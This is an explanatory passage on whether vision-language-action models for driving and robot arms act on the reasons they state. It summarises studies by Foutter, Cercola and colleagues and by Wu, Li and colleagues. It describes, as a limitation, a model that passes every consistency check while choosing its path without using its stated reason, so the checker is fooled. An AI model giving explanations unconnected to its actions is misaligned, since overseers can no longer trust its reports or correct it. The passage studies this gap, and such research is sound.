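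Training can bring a model's stated reasons closer to its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and found that its paths often improved while its explanations stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model with a second network that checks whether the description fits the scene, the reason fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the reason, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the reason. In artificial scenes with rare hazards, the resulting model responded to changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. But as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model can pass every check and still choose its path without using the reason it gives. A robot that always swings to the right could pass by writing "the laptop is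 in the middle, so I will swing right" whenever the laptop was in the middle. To detect this, someone would have to move the laptop and see whether the robot still swings right.

Robot arms have a similar gap between words and actions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to write a plan before moving, such as picking up the soup and then placing it in the basket. On familiar tasks the plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. To address this, they generated several possible movements, predicted the result of each in a simulator, and had a vision-language model pick the one that best fit the plan. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks and did up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods on new combinations of skills. However, the check covers only what is in the plan, so it does nothing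 to protect the laptop if the plan mentions only the mug and the coaster.
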